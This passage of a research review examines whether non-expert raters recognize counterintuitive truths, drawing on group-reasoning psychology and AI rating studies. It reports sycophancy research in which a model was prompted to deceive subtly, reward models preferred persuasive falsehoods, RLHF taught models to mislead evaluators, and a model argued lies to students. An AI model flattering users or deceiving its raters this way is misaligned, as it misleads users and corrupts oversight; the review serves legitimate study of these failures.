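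Another experiment, with 423 people, tested whether arguments become less persuasive as they pass from person to person. Participants who had started with the wrong answer and then changed their minds wrote arguments for the next group to read, for eight generations. The later arguments were as persuasive as the earlier ones, and many writers had rebuilt the reasoning in their own words, sometimes in more detail. However, Claidière and colleagues passed on only complete arguments, so the experiment shows that people who have just changed their minds can write persuasive explanations, but not that they usually do. For rating, this means that an argument can persuade even if an expert hasn't polished it.

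### Majorities and authority

Claidière and colleagues also tested whether people would accept the correct answer because others did. They told participants how 50 earlier people had supposedly answered. In one condition, 45 had given the correct answer and 5 the popular wrong one, and in another the numbers were reversed. Nobody changed their mind in either condition. Other participants saw the same numbers with one argument for each answer. About half of those who had begun with the wrong answer switched, and the majority's opinion made no significant difference.

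The version with two arguments comes closest to an actual rating task, in which a person compares two explained answers. Participants who read both arguments switched to the correct answer about as often as those in the earlier experiment who read only the correct argument, perhaps because the wrong argument contained nothing they had not already thought of.

In the last experiment, the experimenters themselves told 160 participants which answer was correct, with or without an argument. The table shows how many of the people who began with the popular wrong answer switched in each condition. The last column applies these shares to 100 imaginary raters, assuming that 80 begin with the wrong answer and that the other 20 begin with the correct one and keep it. In the actual experiments, between 67% and 80% began with the wrong answer.

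| What participants saw | Share who switched to the correct answer | Votes for the correct answer, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 others gave the correct answer | 0% | 20 |
| An incomplete argument | 22% | 38 |
| The experimenters' word | 39% | 51 |
| Both arguments, and 5 of 50 others gave the correct answer | 47% | 58 |
| A complete argument | 50% | 60 |
| Both arguments, and 45 of 50 others gave the correct answer | 62% | 70 |
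| The experimenters' word and a complete argument | 78% | 82 |

With 80 raters starting out wrong, the correct answer wins the vote if more than 37.5% of them switch. A complete argument persuades enough of them to reach that threshold, but an incomplete one does not. Training then exaggerates the majority's preference. Under the earlier formula with β = 0.1, a policy that initially gave both answers equally often would end up giving the correct one about 98% of the time with the complete argument and less than 1% of the time with the incomplete one. An argument that persuades only half of its readers can therefore teach a model the right answer, as long as it rarely misleads readers who were already right.

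Surprisingly, most people who began with the wrong answer did not accept the experimenters' correction, even though the experimenters had set the puzzle and presumably knew the solution. Those who did accept it often failed to understand it, as only 7 of 22 could give a complete argument. In a follow-up, participants read that another participant had answered yes because the experimenters said it was right. This persuaded an even smaller share, 4 of the 28 who had started out wrong.

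An AI model's answer has less authority than an experimenter's correction, especially when the same model has also given the opposite answer. Developers could tell raters which answer is correct, but then they would not need the ratings. A model can appeal to authority only by citing a source, and on puzzles such appeals achieved little without an argument.

### Discussion

Live discussion worked better than any of these. Claidière and colleagues gave both puzzles to 226 first-year psychology students in Lyon, in 12 classes of 11 to 25. The students first worked alone for several minutes, writing down an answer at regular intervals. In six classes, they then discussed the puzzle with their neighbors and tried to reach a consensus. In the other six, they could look at their neighbors' answers but not talk.

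In the classes that talked, the correct answer spread from student to student, even in a class where only 2 of 14 students began with it and another where only 3 of 24 did. It spread even though the students who had wrong answers after working alone were confident in them. Their average confidence was 8.0 out of 10 for the bat and ball and 8.8 for Paul and Linda, and the most common rating was 10. In the statistical model that Claidière and colleagues fitted, discussion multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5 every minute on both puzzles. At that rate, a class of 24 that began with 3 correct answers would have about 22 after five minutes.

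In the silent classes, where students could look at their neighbors' answers but not discuss them, the odds of a correct answer to the bat-and-ball problem rose by a factor of only about 1.2 a minute, more slowly than when the same students were working alone. On the Paul and Linda problem, the odds hardly changed. Some of these students could see the correct answer on the next desk, but without an argument they had no particular reason to prefer it to their own.

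One of the classes that talked had no correct answers before the discussion and none after it. Discussion helped people recognize a correct answer that somebody had already found, but it did not help this class find one. Similarly, ratings can only reward answers that the model produces.

Trouche and colleagues also had adults and 10-year-olds solve puzzles in small groups. A member with the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even when someone else was more confident, and many participants went on to solve new problems of the same kind by themselves. Trouche and colleagues cite David Moshman and Molly Geil's 1998 experiment with the Wason selection task, in which people decide which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Between 10% and 20% of people solved it alone, compared with 70% to 80% in small groups. Laughlin's studies of group problem-solving are consistent with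 these results.

Mercier explains results like these by an asymmetry between producing and evaluating arguments. Reasoning leads to better results when people spend more effort evaluating other people's arguments and less producing their own, and disagreement makes them do so. This is close to the slogan that evaluation is easier than generation, but it concerns arguments, not bare answers. The puzzle experiments support this claim about arguments, since people who can't recognize "5 cents" as correct can often recognize a good reason for it.

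It is harder to tell how much of the success came from the conversation itself. The students in Lyon had several minutes, could hear the argument from more than one neighbor and were told to agree, while the online participants read a single argument on a screen. The two groups were also made up of different people. An obvious advantage of discussion, though, is that a person who is stuck on one step can ask about it. Raters who work alone from a fixed text can't do this, which is one reason some AI researchers have tried debates between models.

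### Why facts may be different

Claidière and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may not have been very committed to their wrong answers, but respond that revolutionary ideas can also spread quickly among people with a lot to lose. They cite Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which mathematicians promptly accepted although it contradicted beliefs on which David Hilbert and Bertrand Russell had staked their careers. But Gödel had a proof, and the experts who judged it could follow it. The example therefore supports the claim that people accept demonstrable answers, but it is little evidence of whether non-experts will accept a surprising fact.

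For a question like the one about the brain, any argument rests on premises that the rater has to take on trust, so it can't be complete in the same way as the arguments that persuaded half of the online participants. At best, it is like the incomplete arguments, with a gap that the reader can't fill by thinking harder.

On the other hand, people may give others' opinions more weight on questions of fact than on puzzles. Someone who thinks they have worked out that the ball costs 10 cents has a reason to ignore 45 strangers who disagree. Nobody can work out how much of the brain they use by thinking about it, so a rater who respects neuroscientists has good reason to defer to them. A trusted source may therefore do more to convince raters of a surprising fact than the weak effects of majorities and authority on puzzles suggest.

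Nobody in the Paris experiment gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. This is the most reassuring finding, but probably the least transferable to questions whose answers can't be worked out. A rater can reject a wrong answer to the bat and ball problem by adding up the prices, but a false claim about the brain can come with a fluent explanation and an impressive citation, and a rater who checks only the reasoning may find nothing wrong with it.

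## Experiments with surprising facts that cannot be worked out

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin spent decades studying how small groups answer questions. When only one member knows the answer to a mathematical problem, that member usually persuades the others, but on a question of vocabulary or general knowledge, they usually need a second person who already agrees.

### One correct member or two

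Laughlin's explanation was that some correct answers are easier to demonstrate than others. In 1986 Laughlin and A. L. Ellis set out four conditions for a fully demonstrable answer:

- The group agrees on a system of ideas for solving the problem, such as algebra.
- The group has enough information to solve it.
- Members who can't solve it know enough to recognize a correct solution when somebody else proposes one.
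- Members who can solve it have the ability, motivation and time to show the others why the solution is right.

The bat-and-ball puzzle meets all four. The question about the brain does not, at least for non-experts. They may agree that neuroscience can settle it, but they don't have the brain scans and couldn't interpret them if they did. Demonstrability is a matter of degree. Algebra is at one end, questions with no correct answer, such as which painting deserves a prize, are at the other, and facts fall in between.

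Laughlin and other psychologists studied how groups arrive at their answers by having people take a test alone and then again in a group. They compared the groups' answers with those predicted by various rules, called social decision schemes, for turning the members' first answers into a group answer. Under the "truth wins" rule, a group is right if at least one member was right alone, and under "truth-supported wins", it is right if at least two were.

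These rules make very different predictions about truths that few people know. The table shows how often a group of five randomly chosen people would be right under each rule and under simple majority rule.

| Share of people who know the answer | Truth wins | Truth-supported wins | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 8% | 1% |
| 20% | 67% | 26% | 6% |
| 40% | 92% | 66% | 32% |

Laughlin and Ellis found that truth wins on mathematical problems, but a vocabulary test gave a different result. Laughlin, Kerr and colleagues (1975), in *Group size, member ability, and social decision schemes on an intellective task*, tested 510 college students on the first part of the Terman Concept Mastery Test, which asks whether pairs of difficult words have the same or opposite meanings. The students took it alone, and most then retook it in groups of two to five. Of the nine schemes the researchers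 proposed in advance, truth-supported wins fit the results best, especially in larger groups and among high-ability students. A scheme derived from 240 earlier groups fit even better. It combined truth-supported wins with strong pressure on a single correct member to conform, and some improvement in groups where nobody had been right.

Laughlin, Kerr and colleagues (1976), in *Social decision schemes of the same four-person groups*, ruled out the possibility that some groups are simply better at listening by giving the same groups two tests. The participants were 501 high-school girls, some of whom worked alone for comparison. The Remote Associates Test asks for a word that links three others, as "cheese" links "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". On this test, groups followed the truth-wins pattern, in which one correct member is enough. The Otis test of mental ability mixes vocabulary with reasoning,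 and on it a single correct member again met strong pressure to conform. Groups followed the truth-supported pattern when three or four members knew the answer, and they also improved somewhat by working together when two members or none did.

The Remote Associates Test involves no mathematics, yet one correct member was enough to win over the group. Anyone who speaks English can check "cheese" against phrases they already know. So a correct answer can persuade people without a formal proof, as long as it connects things they remember. A percentage of the brain or the definition of a rare word usually doesn't do this.

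These experiments are the closest laboratory evidence that people reject a surprising fact unless they already believe it. They may overstate the difficulty for raters, because a student who disagrees with three others may give way before anyone seriously considers the answer, whereas a rater works alone and sees the true and false answers side by side. They may also understate it, because neither test consisted of popular misconceptions. Many of the students who were wrong had probably guessed, and misinformed raters should be harder to persuade than students who guessed.

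Laughlin's later work suggests that people find it easier to reject errors than to recognize truths. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared four-person groups with sets of four people working separately on problems that required inferring a rule from evidence. The groups did as well as the best of the four individuals at rejecting hypotheses that the evidence contradicted, but only as well as the second-best at recognizing the correct one. For example, anyone can show that "odd numbers" is the wrong rule for the sequence 2, 4, 8. But "each number doubles" and "even numbers in rising order" both fit, and no argument can settle which is right without another example.

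When a rater compares two answers, rejecting the false one has the same effect as recognizing the true one. An answer about how much of the brain we use might therefore be more convincing if it argued against the 10% figure using something the rater already knows, such as how much harm a small stroke can do, than if it argued for "nearly all of it". This is only a suggestion, because nobody in the experiment judged surprising facts.

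### Science that contradicts intuition

Some facts are hard to recognize as true even for people who have learned them. Young children tend to think that air is empty space and that plants, which don't seem to move, aren't alive. These intuitions appear to persist after science lessons that contradict them.

In *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, Shtulman and Young (2024) had American college students judge 480 statements true or false as quickly as they could. They matched counterintuitive statements such as "bubbles have weight" with intuitive ones such as "bricks have weight". Half of the counterintuitive statements were false, like "rainbows occupy space", so a student couldn't score well by assuming that surprising statements were true.

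In the first study, with 100 students, the odds of a correct judgment were 6.3 times as high for intuitive statements as for counterintuitive ones. An increase of that size in the odds would raise accuracy from 80% to 96%. Correct judgments took an average of 1,064 milliseconds for counterintuitive statements and 940 for intuitive ones. In the second study, with 138 students, the odds were 4.4 times as high for intuitive statements, and correct judgments of counterintuitive ones took 120 milliseconds longer.

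A delay of an eighth of a second makes no practical difference to a rater who spends minutes on a question. Shtulman and Young interpret it as a sign that the student has to override an intuitive answer that conflicts with the scientific one. A tired or hurried rater may fail to do this. Expertise reduces the delay, but even science professors are slower and less accurate on counterintuitive statements than on matched intuitive ones.

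Shtulman and Young tried two ways of helping students judge the statements correctly. In the first study, some students saw a scientific image, such as a diagram with an arrow for gravity, for two seconds between statements. Their odds of a correct judgment were about 1.5 times those of students who saw everyday images, such as dumbbells, or no images. In the second study, students took a seven-minute tutorial on either life or matter, which explained the science and refuted common misconceptions. Their accuracy on counterintuitive statements in that subject rose from 81% to 92%, and the gap between intuitive and counterintuitive statements shrank from 10 percentage points to 4. The gap in the other subject did not shrink. Neither the images nor the tutorials reduced the delay.

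The statements after the tutorial concerned new examples, so students had to apply a principle instead of repeating what they had just read. Developers could therefore teach raters useful principles without knowing in advance which questions will come up. They would need a separate tutorial for each subject, though, and many myths don't fall under a general principle. For example, knowing that the 10% figure is false doesn't help anyone judge a claim about knuckle-cracking.

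Even before the tutorial, these students judged about four in five counterintuitive statements correctly, so the majority was presumably right about most of them. But they had almost certainly met the relevant science at school, which made them more like informed raters with a competing intuition than misinformed raters. The experiment suggests that raters have a good chance of recognizing a surprising truth they have already learned, but leaves open whether they can recognize one they haven't.

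### Groups judging true and false claims

For *Getting it right*, Burdea and Woon (2025) chose statements that people were much less likely to have studied. In a 2019 laboratory experiment, 250 University of Pittsburgh students judged claims about topics such as unemployment, refugee numbers and gun deaths. Half of the 32 statements were true. For the 16 that came from politicians, Burdea and Woon relied on verdicts from PolitiFact, a fact-checking organization.

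The students voted in groups of five, and each earned a $1 bonus if the majority was correct. Some groups voted without any contact, while others could first exchange typed messages for up to three minutes. Discussion raised the share of correct group decisions from 53% to 60%, but the effect depended heavily on what students believed beforehand. Burdea and Woon classed a statement as easy if more than 60% of students had leaned toward the correct answer before any contact with their group, and as hard if fewer than 40% had.

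| Statements | Correct individual votes, without discussion | Correct individual votes, after discussion | Correct group decisions, without discussion | Correct group decisions, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 77% | 81% | 92% | 83% |
| Medium | 52% | 57% | 52% | 56% |
| Hard | 33% | 44% | 22% | 44% |

Discussion therefore helped most when the majority started out wrong, doubling the groups' success in those cases. But most groups still reached the wrong decision on hard statements. In the Lyon classes, by contrast, a few students who had solved a puzzle could convince nearly everyone else within minutes.

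On the easy statements, discussion raised individual students' accuracy from 77% to 81% but lowered their groups' accuracy from about 92% to 83%. Burdea and Woon suggest that discussion may have spread doubt, but they note that this doesn't fit all of their results. Another possible explanation is that students who had talked no longer voted independently. Between 65% and 70% of their votes were unanimous, compared with 15% to 20% without discussion. If five people vote independently, the majority will be right 92% of the time when each has a 77% chance of being right, and 95% of the time when each has an 81% chance. But a group that always votes together can only be as accurate as one person, and the groups that talked came close to that.

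A developer who lets raters confer might see the same trade-off. Each rater would judge a little better, but they would share more of their remaining mistakes, which would worsen results on questions that most raters already had right.

The conversations help explain why so many groups stayed wrong. Two assistants classified every message, and on hard statements only about a quarter of messages contained a fact or an argument. One group had to judge the false statement that the number of unauthorized immigrants in the United States had risen since 2007. Its entire discussion consisted of four members saying they thought it was true, without offering a reason that anyone else could question.

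Group accuracy on individual statements ranged from 0% to 100%. Every group that discussed whether the first Summer Olympics, in 1896, took place in Rome correctly rejected the claim. The Games took place in Athens, and a student who mentioned this probably reminded the others of something they half knew. But every group that discussed whether 90% of Americans want stronger background checks on gun sales got it wrong. PolitiFact had rated that claim true, but a student who believes it probably can't cite the polls to answer a persuasive-sounding argument that 90% is implausibly high.

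Before contact with their group, the students assigned an average probability of 39% to the correct answer on hard statements, so they were closer to uninformed than to firmly misinformed. Even so, that average rose only to 43% after discussion and a vote.

Without discussion, the average fell from 39% to 36% after students saw how the others had voted. They treated each vote as if it were right about 57% of the time, slightly above the actual rate of 52% in those sessions. On the puzzles, a reported majority of 45 to 5 had persuaded nobody. People seem more willing to learn from others' opinions on questions of fact than on puzzles, but on hard statements those opinions favored the wrong answer.

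### Taking an expert's word

Mercier and colleagues (2019), in *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs*, tested how readily people defer to somebody who has proved reliable. Participants in the United States and Japan saw ten pairs of squiggly lines and judged which line in each pair was longer. There was little room for argument about the lines, so participants had to rely on their eyes or on somebody else's answer. On the tenth pair, most people misjudged by eye which line was longer.

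After judging each pair, participants saw what one or more earlier participants had supposedly answered and could change their minds. For the first nine pairs, they then learned who had been right. Mercier and colleagues had made up the earlier answers so that, by the tenth pair, participants would have good reason to trust the people who had supposedly given them. In one version, a single person had been right every time. In another, the majority of seven people had always been right. In the third, one person had been right whenever they were confident.

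In a pilot study with 151 Americans, most of those who misjudged the tenth pair switched to the correct answer: 82% of those who saw the answers of the person who was always right, 80% of those who saw the majority's and 58% of those who saw the confident person's. Most people also switched in the main experiment, except for Japanese participants who saw the confident person's answers. They did not seem to treat confidence as a sign of accuracy.

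These rates are far above the 39% who accepted the experimenters' answer to the Paul-and-Linda puzzle when it came without an argument. This supports the idea that people defer more readily on questions they can't reason out. But participants in the line experiment had also watched the expert succeed and could earn a bonus for accuracy, so the comparison isn't clean.

People were much less likely to switch to the expert's answer when they had only read about the expert's success. In a second experiment, Mercier and colleagues had new participants judge the same lines without seeing anyone else's answers until the tenth pair. Participants then read a message that described the expert's record and gave the expert's answer. In the two versions where cultural differences over confidence played no part, the odds of switching were 65% lower in the United States and 92% lower in Japan than when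 people had seen the record for themselves. If 75% of people switched after seeing the record, then about 51% in the United States and 19% in Japan would switch after reading about it.

Raters usually know an expert's record only from a description, if at all. If they accept a claim because it begins "according to neurologists", they are trusting people whose successes they have never witnessed. A rater who has relied on a particular encyclopedia for years can better judge its reliability, and may trust it more than a stranger's recommendation.

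Accepting an answer on trust is different from recognizing that it is correct. Participants who switched could not see that the other line was longer, and they chose it because somebody reliable had chosen it. But the two produce the same training data. A rater who picks "nearly all of it" out of respect for the cited neurologist gives the reward model the same comparison as a rater who knows about brain scans.

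The difference appears when a false answer cites the trusted source. Of the same 100 British teachers, 26 know the truth about the brain, 26 have no view and 48 believe the myth. Suppose that half of the 74 who don't know the truth defer to whichever answer cites a respectable source, and everyone else votes as before. The true answer gets about 70 votes instead of 39 if it has the citation, and about 33 if the myth has it. Raters who defer are only as reliable as the citations, and a model can invent a citation or misreport a real one.

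Developers can't easily find out which raters are deferring by asking for their reasons. Mercier and colleagues invited participants to write an argument that would persuade the next person. Among those who had switched out of deference, more than half mentioned the expert in only one group, the Americans who had followed a majority, where 57% did. Some gave visual reasons, although the lines had looked different to them before they heard from the expert. A more reliable test would attribute the false answer to the same source. Raters who were relying on the source should then switch to the false answer, while those who recognize the truth should still choose it.

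## Experiments in which non-experts rate AI answers unaided

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, choose between AI-written answers that defended popular misconceptions and answers that corrected them. This is much closer to real rating than having students judge vocabulary or squiggly lines. The researchers worked at the AI company Anthropic and were studying sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users instead of telling them the truth. The models they used, Claude 1.3 and Claude 2, are long obsolete, so the exact rates no longer apply to current models, but the people who do the rating have presumably changed much less.

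### Choosing between a myth and its correction

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions. About 75 came from TruthfulQA and about 50 from *Maintenance Phase*, a podcast about health and diet myths. GPT-4 wrote the rest, and one of the researchers checked them using a web search and GPT-4. In each case, a user stated the misconception as their own belief and asked the model to comment.

A version of Claude 1.3 wrote both answers. For the false answer, the researchers told it to deceive people subtly, generated 4,096 attempts and kept the one a reward model scored highest. For the true answer, it explained why the user was wrong. The paper describes no such selection for the true answers, so the false ones were probably more polished. For example, when the user thought the sun looks yellow from space, the model agreed in the false answer and attributed the white sun in photographs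 to filters on NASA's cameras. In the true answer, it explained that the atmosphere scatters blue light, which makes the sun look yellow from Earth. A rater who knows nothing about NASA's cameras or light scattering can't easily tell which explanation is invented.

Five workers compared each pair, for 1,330 choices in all. They had all passed a screening test. The researchers told them not to look anything up and asked only which answer was better, without mentioning truth, as in much ordinary rating work.

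Workers usually chose the true answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions became more difficult. Sharma and colleagues graph how often individual workers chose the false answer on a scale marked up to 40%, so the rate seems to have been no more than about half even for the hardest misconceptions. They also counted which answer the majority of the five workers preferred, and suggest that combining more people's judgments could improve reward models. As with Burdea and Woon's groups, this helps only if workers make their mistakes independently. If each of five workers has a 30% chance of picking the false answer, the majority will pick it 16% of the time. But if the average is 30% because nearly everyone gets some misconceptions wrong and almost nobody gets the others wrong, a vote among five workers corrects very little.

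#### What made a misconception difficult

The researchers set the eight difficulty levels by asking Claude 2 whether each misconception was true or false, then ranking the misconceptions by the probability it gave to "true". For 76% of them, that probability was below 1%. Since the levels are about the same size, the first six must differ mostly by fractions of a percentage point. The claim that humans use 10% of their brain is at level three, although nearly half of the British teachers in Dekker and colleagues' survey believed it. The same level includes "subsets of uncountable sets are countable", a claim about infinity on which most people have no opinion. Workers did worse at the higher levels, so the ranking has some value, but it is a poor guide to how many people believe a misconception.

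Sharma and colleagues warn that some of the misconceptions they used may be true. Any true ones are probably among the hardest, because they rated a misconception as harder when Claude 2 gave it a higher probability of being true. The hardest level includes "protein deficiency is a major cause of malnutrition in developing countries" and "learning foreign languages improves your critical thinking", and a well-informed person could defend either. Workers who chose the supposedly false answer may sometimes have been right, which would make the decline at the hardest levels look steeper than it was.

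#### What the workers believed beforehand

The paper doesn't report what each worker believed before reading the answers, so its results can't separate recognition from prior knowledge or luck. Suppose 60 workers in 100 choose the true answer. Perhaps 20 of them already knew it, and the other 80 workers guessed. Perhaps 60 already knew it, and 40 held the misconception and kept it. Or perhaps 20 already knew it, 80 held the misconception, and the explanation persuaded half of those 80. Seeing the true answer helped people only in the last case. All three cases produce the same ratings and would train the same model, but they lead to different predictions for a question that hardly anyone can already answer.

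Still, the experiment is moderately encouraging, because the workers chose the true answer most of the time even though a model had written the false answers to deceive them and the researchers had picked those answers from thousands of attempts. Ordinary rating tasks rarely include such carefully prepared falsehoods, at least before training begins to favor them.

### A reward model on the same misconceptions

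Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 on the same misconceptions. Its training data combined people's judgments of how helpful answers were with AI judgments of how harmless they were. The model scored the persuasive false answer above a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right," for 95% of the misconceptions. A correction that explained the error usually scored higher than the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

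An explanation therefore made a large difference to the reward model, as it did to people solving puzzles. A person rating helpfulness might agree with a bare correction but mark it down because it is not much use, so the 95% is not evidence that raters believed the myths. There is no human figure to compare with the 95% because the workers in this experiment never saw the bare corrections.

In another test, the researchers told Claude 1.3 to produce sycophantic answers, generated 4,096 for each misconception, and used the reward model to select the highest-scoring one. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected answers still endorsed the false belief. A judge that always picked a truthful answer when there was one would have reduced this to about 25%, because about a quarter of these misconceptions had no truthful answer among the 4,096. The reward model therefore selected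 a truthful answer in only about a third of the cases where one was available.

The answering model was instructed to mislead, so these figures do not predict what ordinary training would produce. Across all the misconceptions, selecting answers with the reward model made them more truthful. When the researchers added a request for factual accuracy to the start of the conversation being scored, the same reward model selected truthful answers more often, although still less often than the perfect judge. The reward model evidently already contained some of the information needed to tell truth from falsehood, but its ordinary scores gave that information too little weight.

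One likely reason is that raters reward agreement as well as truth. Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's existing rating data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted raters' choices from these features with about 71% accuracy. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, but being truthful also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points. An answer can be both truthful and agreeable on most questions, but the two preferences conflict when the user states a misconception.

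### Errors that raters miss

A rater who can't check an answer may judge it by its tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024), one group of crowd workers marked errors in AI-written texts and another rated the texts' overall quality. The texts were product descriptions, how-to guides and summaries of news articles, written by models that are now obsolete. Refusing to answer lowered the quality ratings most. Factual errors lowered them much less, so an overall rating can easily fail to reflect them.

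Hosking and colleagues then told the models to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if they were experts. Workers did not see these instructions. The researchers checked a sample of the texts themselves and compared the rate of factual errors they found with the rate the workers found. The table shows how much lower the workers' rate was.

| Tone of the text | Shortfall in the workers' rate of factual errors |
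|---|---|
| Cautious | 5 percentage points |
| Ordinary | 16 percentage points |
| Assertive | 22 percentage points |

Workers reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in the ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Overall quality ratings also rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68), but this might partly be because better answers sound more assured.

In another part of the study, workers sometimes saw a text that answered a different question from the one above it. They correctly marked it down for irrelevance, but also reported more factual errors in it, despite instructions to judge factual accuracy separately from the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people's general impression of an answer influences how they judge its details. A correct answer that seems absurd to a misinformed rater could also suffer from this. However, none of these texts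 dealt with popular misconceptions, and missing an error is different from rejecting a correct answer. The results apply most directly to uninformed raters, who have little besides tone to judge by.

Training on human preferences can make such errors harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), experienced readers had three minutes to judge an AI answer about a long passage, and student programmers had ten minutes to judge an AI-written program. After the model was trained this way, the share of wrong answers that the readers approved rose by 24 percentage points, and the share of wrong programs that the programmers approved rose by 18 points. The readers had the passage and the programmers could run the code, so non-experts with nothing to check against would probably do no better.

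*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), a small experiment, found no benefit from showing raters the model's reasoning. Nineteen undergraduates judged answers to competition-style mathematics problems, and half of the answers were wrong. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's working. With 152 judgments in each condition, the difference is about four judgments and could easily be chance. The students had passed a mathematics test to take part, and many could presumably solve the problems themselves, so their high accuracy may reflect that ability as much as an ability to recognize correct answers.

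Zhu and colleagues also ran larger tests with AI judges instead of people, partly on questions from TruthfulQA. The most accurate models' explanations tended to be the least useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, mainly because judges had more trouble spotting those models' wrong answers. Current models make fewer mistakes than those of 2023, but the older experiments may understate how hard the remaining mistakes are to spot.

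### Recording what people believe first

Newer experiments have begun to fill the main gap in Sharma and colleagues' study by asking people what they believe before they read anything from an AI. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people set a slider to the probability that a factual claim was true. They could not leave it at 50%, so everyone had to take a side. They then read an AI answer and set the slider again. The experiment also included matters of opinion and varied how detailed and confident the AI's answers were.

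Wu and colleagues found that detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed people's beliefs most. Very confident answers also moved the belief slider, but less often past its midpoint. This complicates Hosking and colleagues' finding that workers trusted assertive texts more. To accept a counterintuitive truth, a misinformed rater has to reverse their verdict, and a measured tone with plenty of detail may work better for that than a very confident one. But Wu and colleagues measured movement toward the AI's position, not toward the truth. People also moved away from the AI's position surprisingly often, in many cases because they had misread which side it was on. Some errors in rating data may come from such misreadings instead of from misconceptions.

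In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) directly compared true and false arguments. In their first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and said how confident they were. In an earlier test, 90 other students had averaged 47% on these questions, slightly worse than guessing, and on one question only 19% chose the correct answer. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, a since-retired OpenAI model, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer and allowed to lie. After each discussion, the student answered again and learned the correct answer.

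For the last discussion, Jones and colleagues picked a question on which the student was unsure, with an average confidence of 21 on a scale from 0 to 100, and had the model argue against the student's answer. 76% of students switched when the model argued for the truth and 82% when it argued for a falsehood, a difference that was not statistically significant. Students were close to uninformed before the discussion, with 51% accuracy on these questions, and no better informed after it, with 47%.

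The first discussion is more relevant to misinformed raters, because it concerned questions on which students were very confident, and they had not yet seen whether the model was reliable. Among students who had been wrong, 81% switched when the model argued for the truth, while 61% of those who had been right switched when it argued for a falsehood. This gap could be due to chance, since the model disagreed with only about half of the students in the first discussion. But across their four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that true arguments had an advantage only among people who were already very confident.

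More confident students were harder to persuade. Each additional 10 points of confidence lowered the odds of switching by about 11%, so a student at 90 had less than half the odds of a student at 20. But most students who were confidently wrong still switched when given a true argument. This fits Graham's conclusion that most confident errors are guesses. Someone who is confidently right, by contrast, often knows something that a false argument has to contradict.

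These rates don't carry over directly to rating, because each student heard only one side. Suppose 80 of 100 raters are confidently wrong and 20 are confidently right, and the model persuades them at the rates from the first discussion. About 85 would end up with the correct answer if the model argued only for the truth, and about 8 if it argued only for the myth. A rater who compares two answers sees the arguments for both, but the experiment doesn't show which would be more persuasive.

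In the rest of the study, when students learned the correct answer after each discussion, they came to trust a model that was always right far more than one that was always wrong. They followed the always-right model's advice 67% of the time and the always-wrong model's 21% of the time. Without that feedback, students followed the always-wrong model 48% of the time and the always-right model 38% of the time. Raters seldom find out whether the answer they chose was correct, so experience alone is unlikely to teach them when to distrust a model.

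A rating experiment could record raters' beliefs with a survey like the one described in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025). In that survey, people rated psychological misconceptions, including the claim that we use only 10% of our brains, from "definitely false" to "definitely true" before they discussed their strongest false belief with an AI. Researchers could later show the raters paired answers like those Sharma and colleagues used. They would have to leave some time between the survey and the ratings so that raters did not defend an answer they had just given, as in Meyer and Frederick's experiment.

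## Experiments in which raters are given sources, critiques or debates

A rater who doesn't know how much of the brain people use can still check whether an encyclopedia entry supports the answer "nearly all of it". Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI built a training method around this easier task in *WebGPT* (2021). They trained GPT-3 to search the web through Bing, copy passages from the pages it found and write an answer based on them. Raters could see the passages when they compared pairs of answers.

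### Judging support instead of truth

Nakano and colleagues collected about 21,500 comparisons, each taking about ten minutes. For each answer, raters could grade the trustworthiness of its sources and mark how well they supported each claim. Raters then chose the better answer overall, treating unsupported claims as the most serious fault. In nine out of ten tasks, only this final choice was required. Raters did not have to research the facts themselves, because the developers thought this would be difficult and subjective.

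The method suits misinformed raters particularly well because they can report that the encyclopedia supports the other answer while still believing the 10% figure. But under the instructions, a claim also counted as supported if it was common knowledge. People who hold a popular misconception presumably regard it as common knowledge, so they could accept it without a source.

On TruthfulQA, the best WebGPT model answered 75% of the questions truthfully and 54% both truthfully and informatively. The second figure is the bigger improvement over GPT-3, which replied "I have no comment" to about half of the questions when given its most cautious prompt. WebGPT nearly always tried to answer.

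It is hard to tell how much the raters contributed to this. The model had first learned to browse by imitating about 6,000 human demonstrations, and Bing had already filtered out many unreliable pages. All the WebGPT models tested on TruthfulQA used the raters' comparisons, so they can't be compared with a version that didn't. 98% of the comparisons concerned questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and most of those questions have nothing to do with popular myths.

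Nakano and colleagues expected references to make raters agree more, since it is easier to specify how to judge whether a claim is supported than whether it is true. Their raters agreed 73% of the time, about the same as InstructGPT's raters, who had no references. The tasks were too different for a close comparison, but there is no sign of a large improvement.

### When a false claim has sources too

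Raters can tell true answers from false ones by checking their sources only if the false answers lack support. If a model can cite a respectable page for the myth as well as one for the truth, the rater has to choose the answer that seems more plausible. WebGPT sometimes found support for falsehoods. For example, when asked whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

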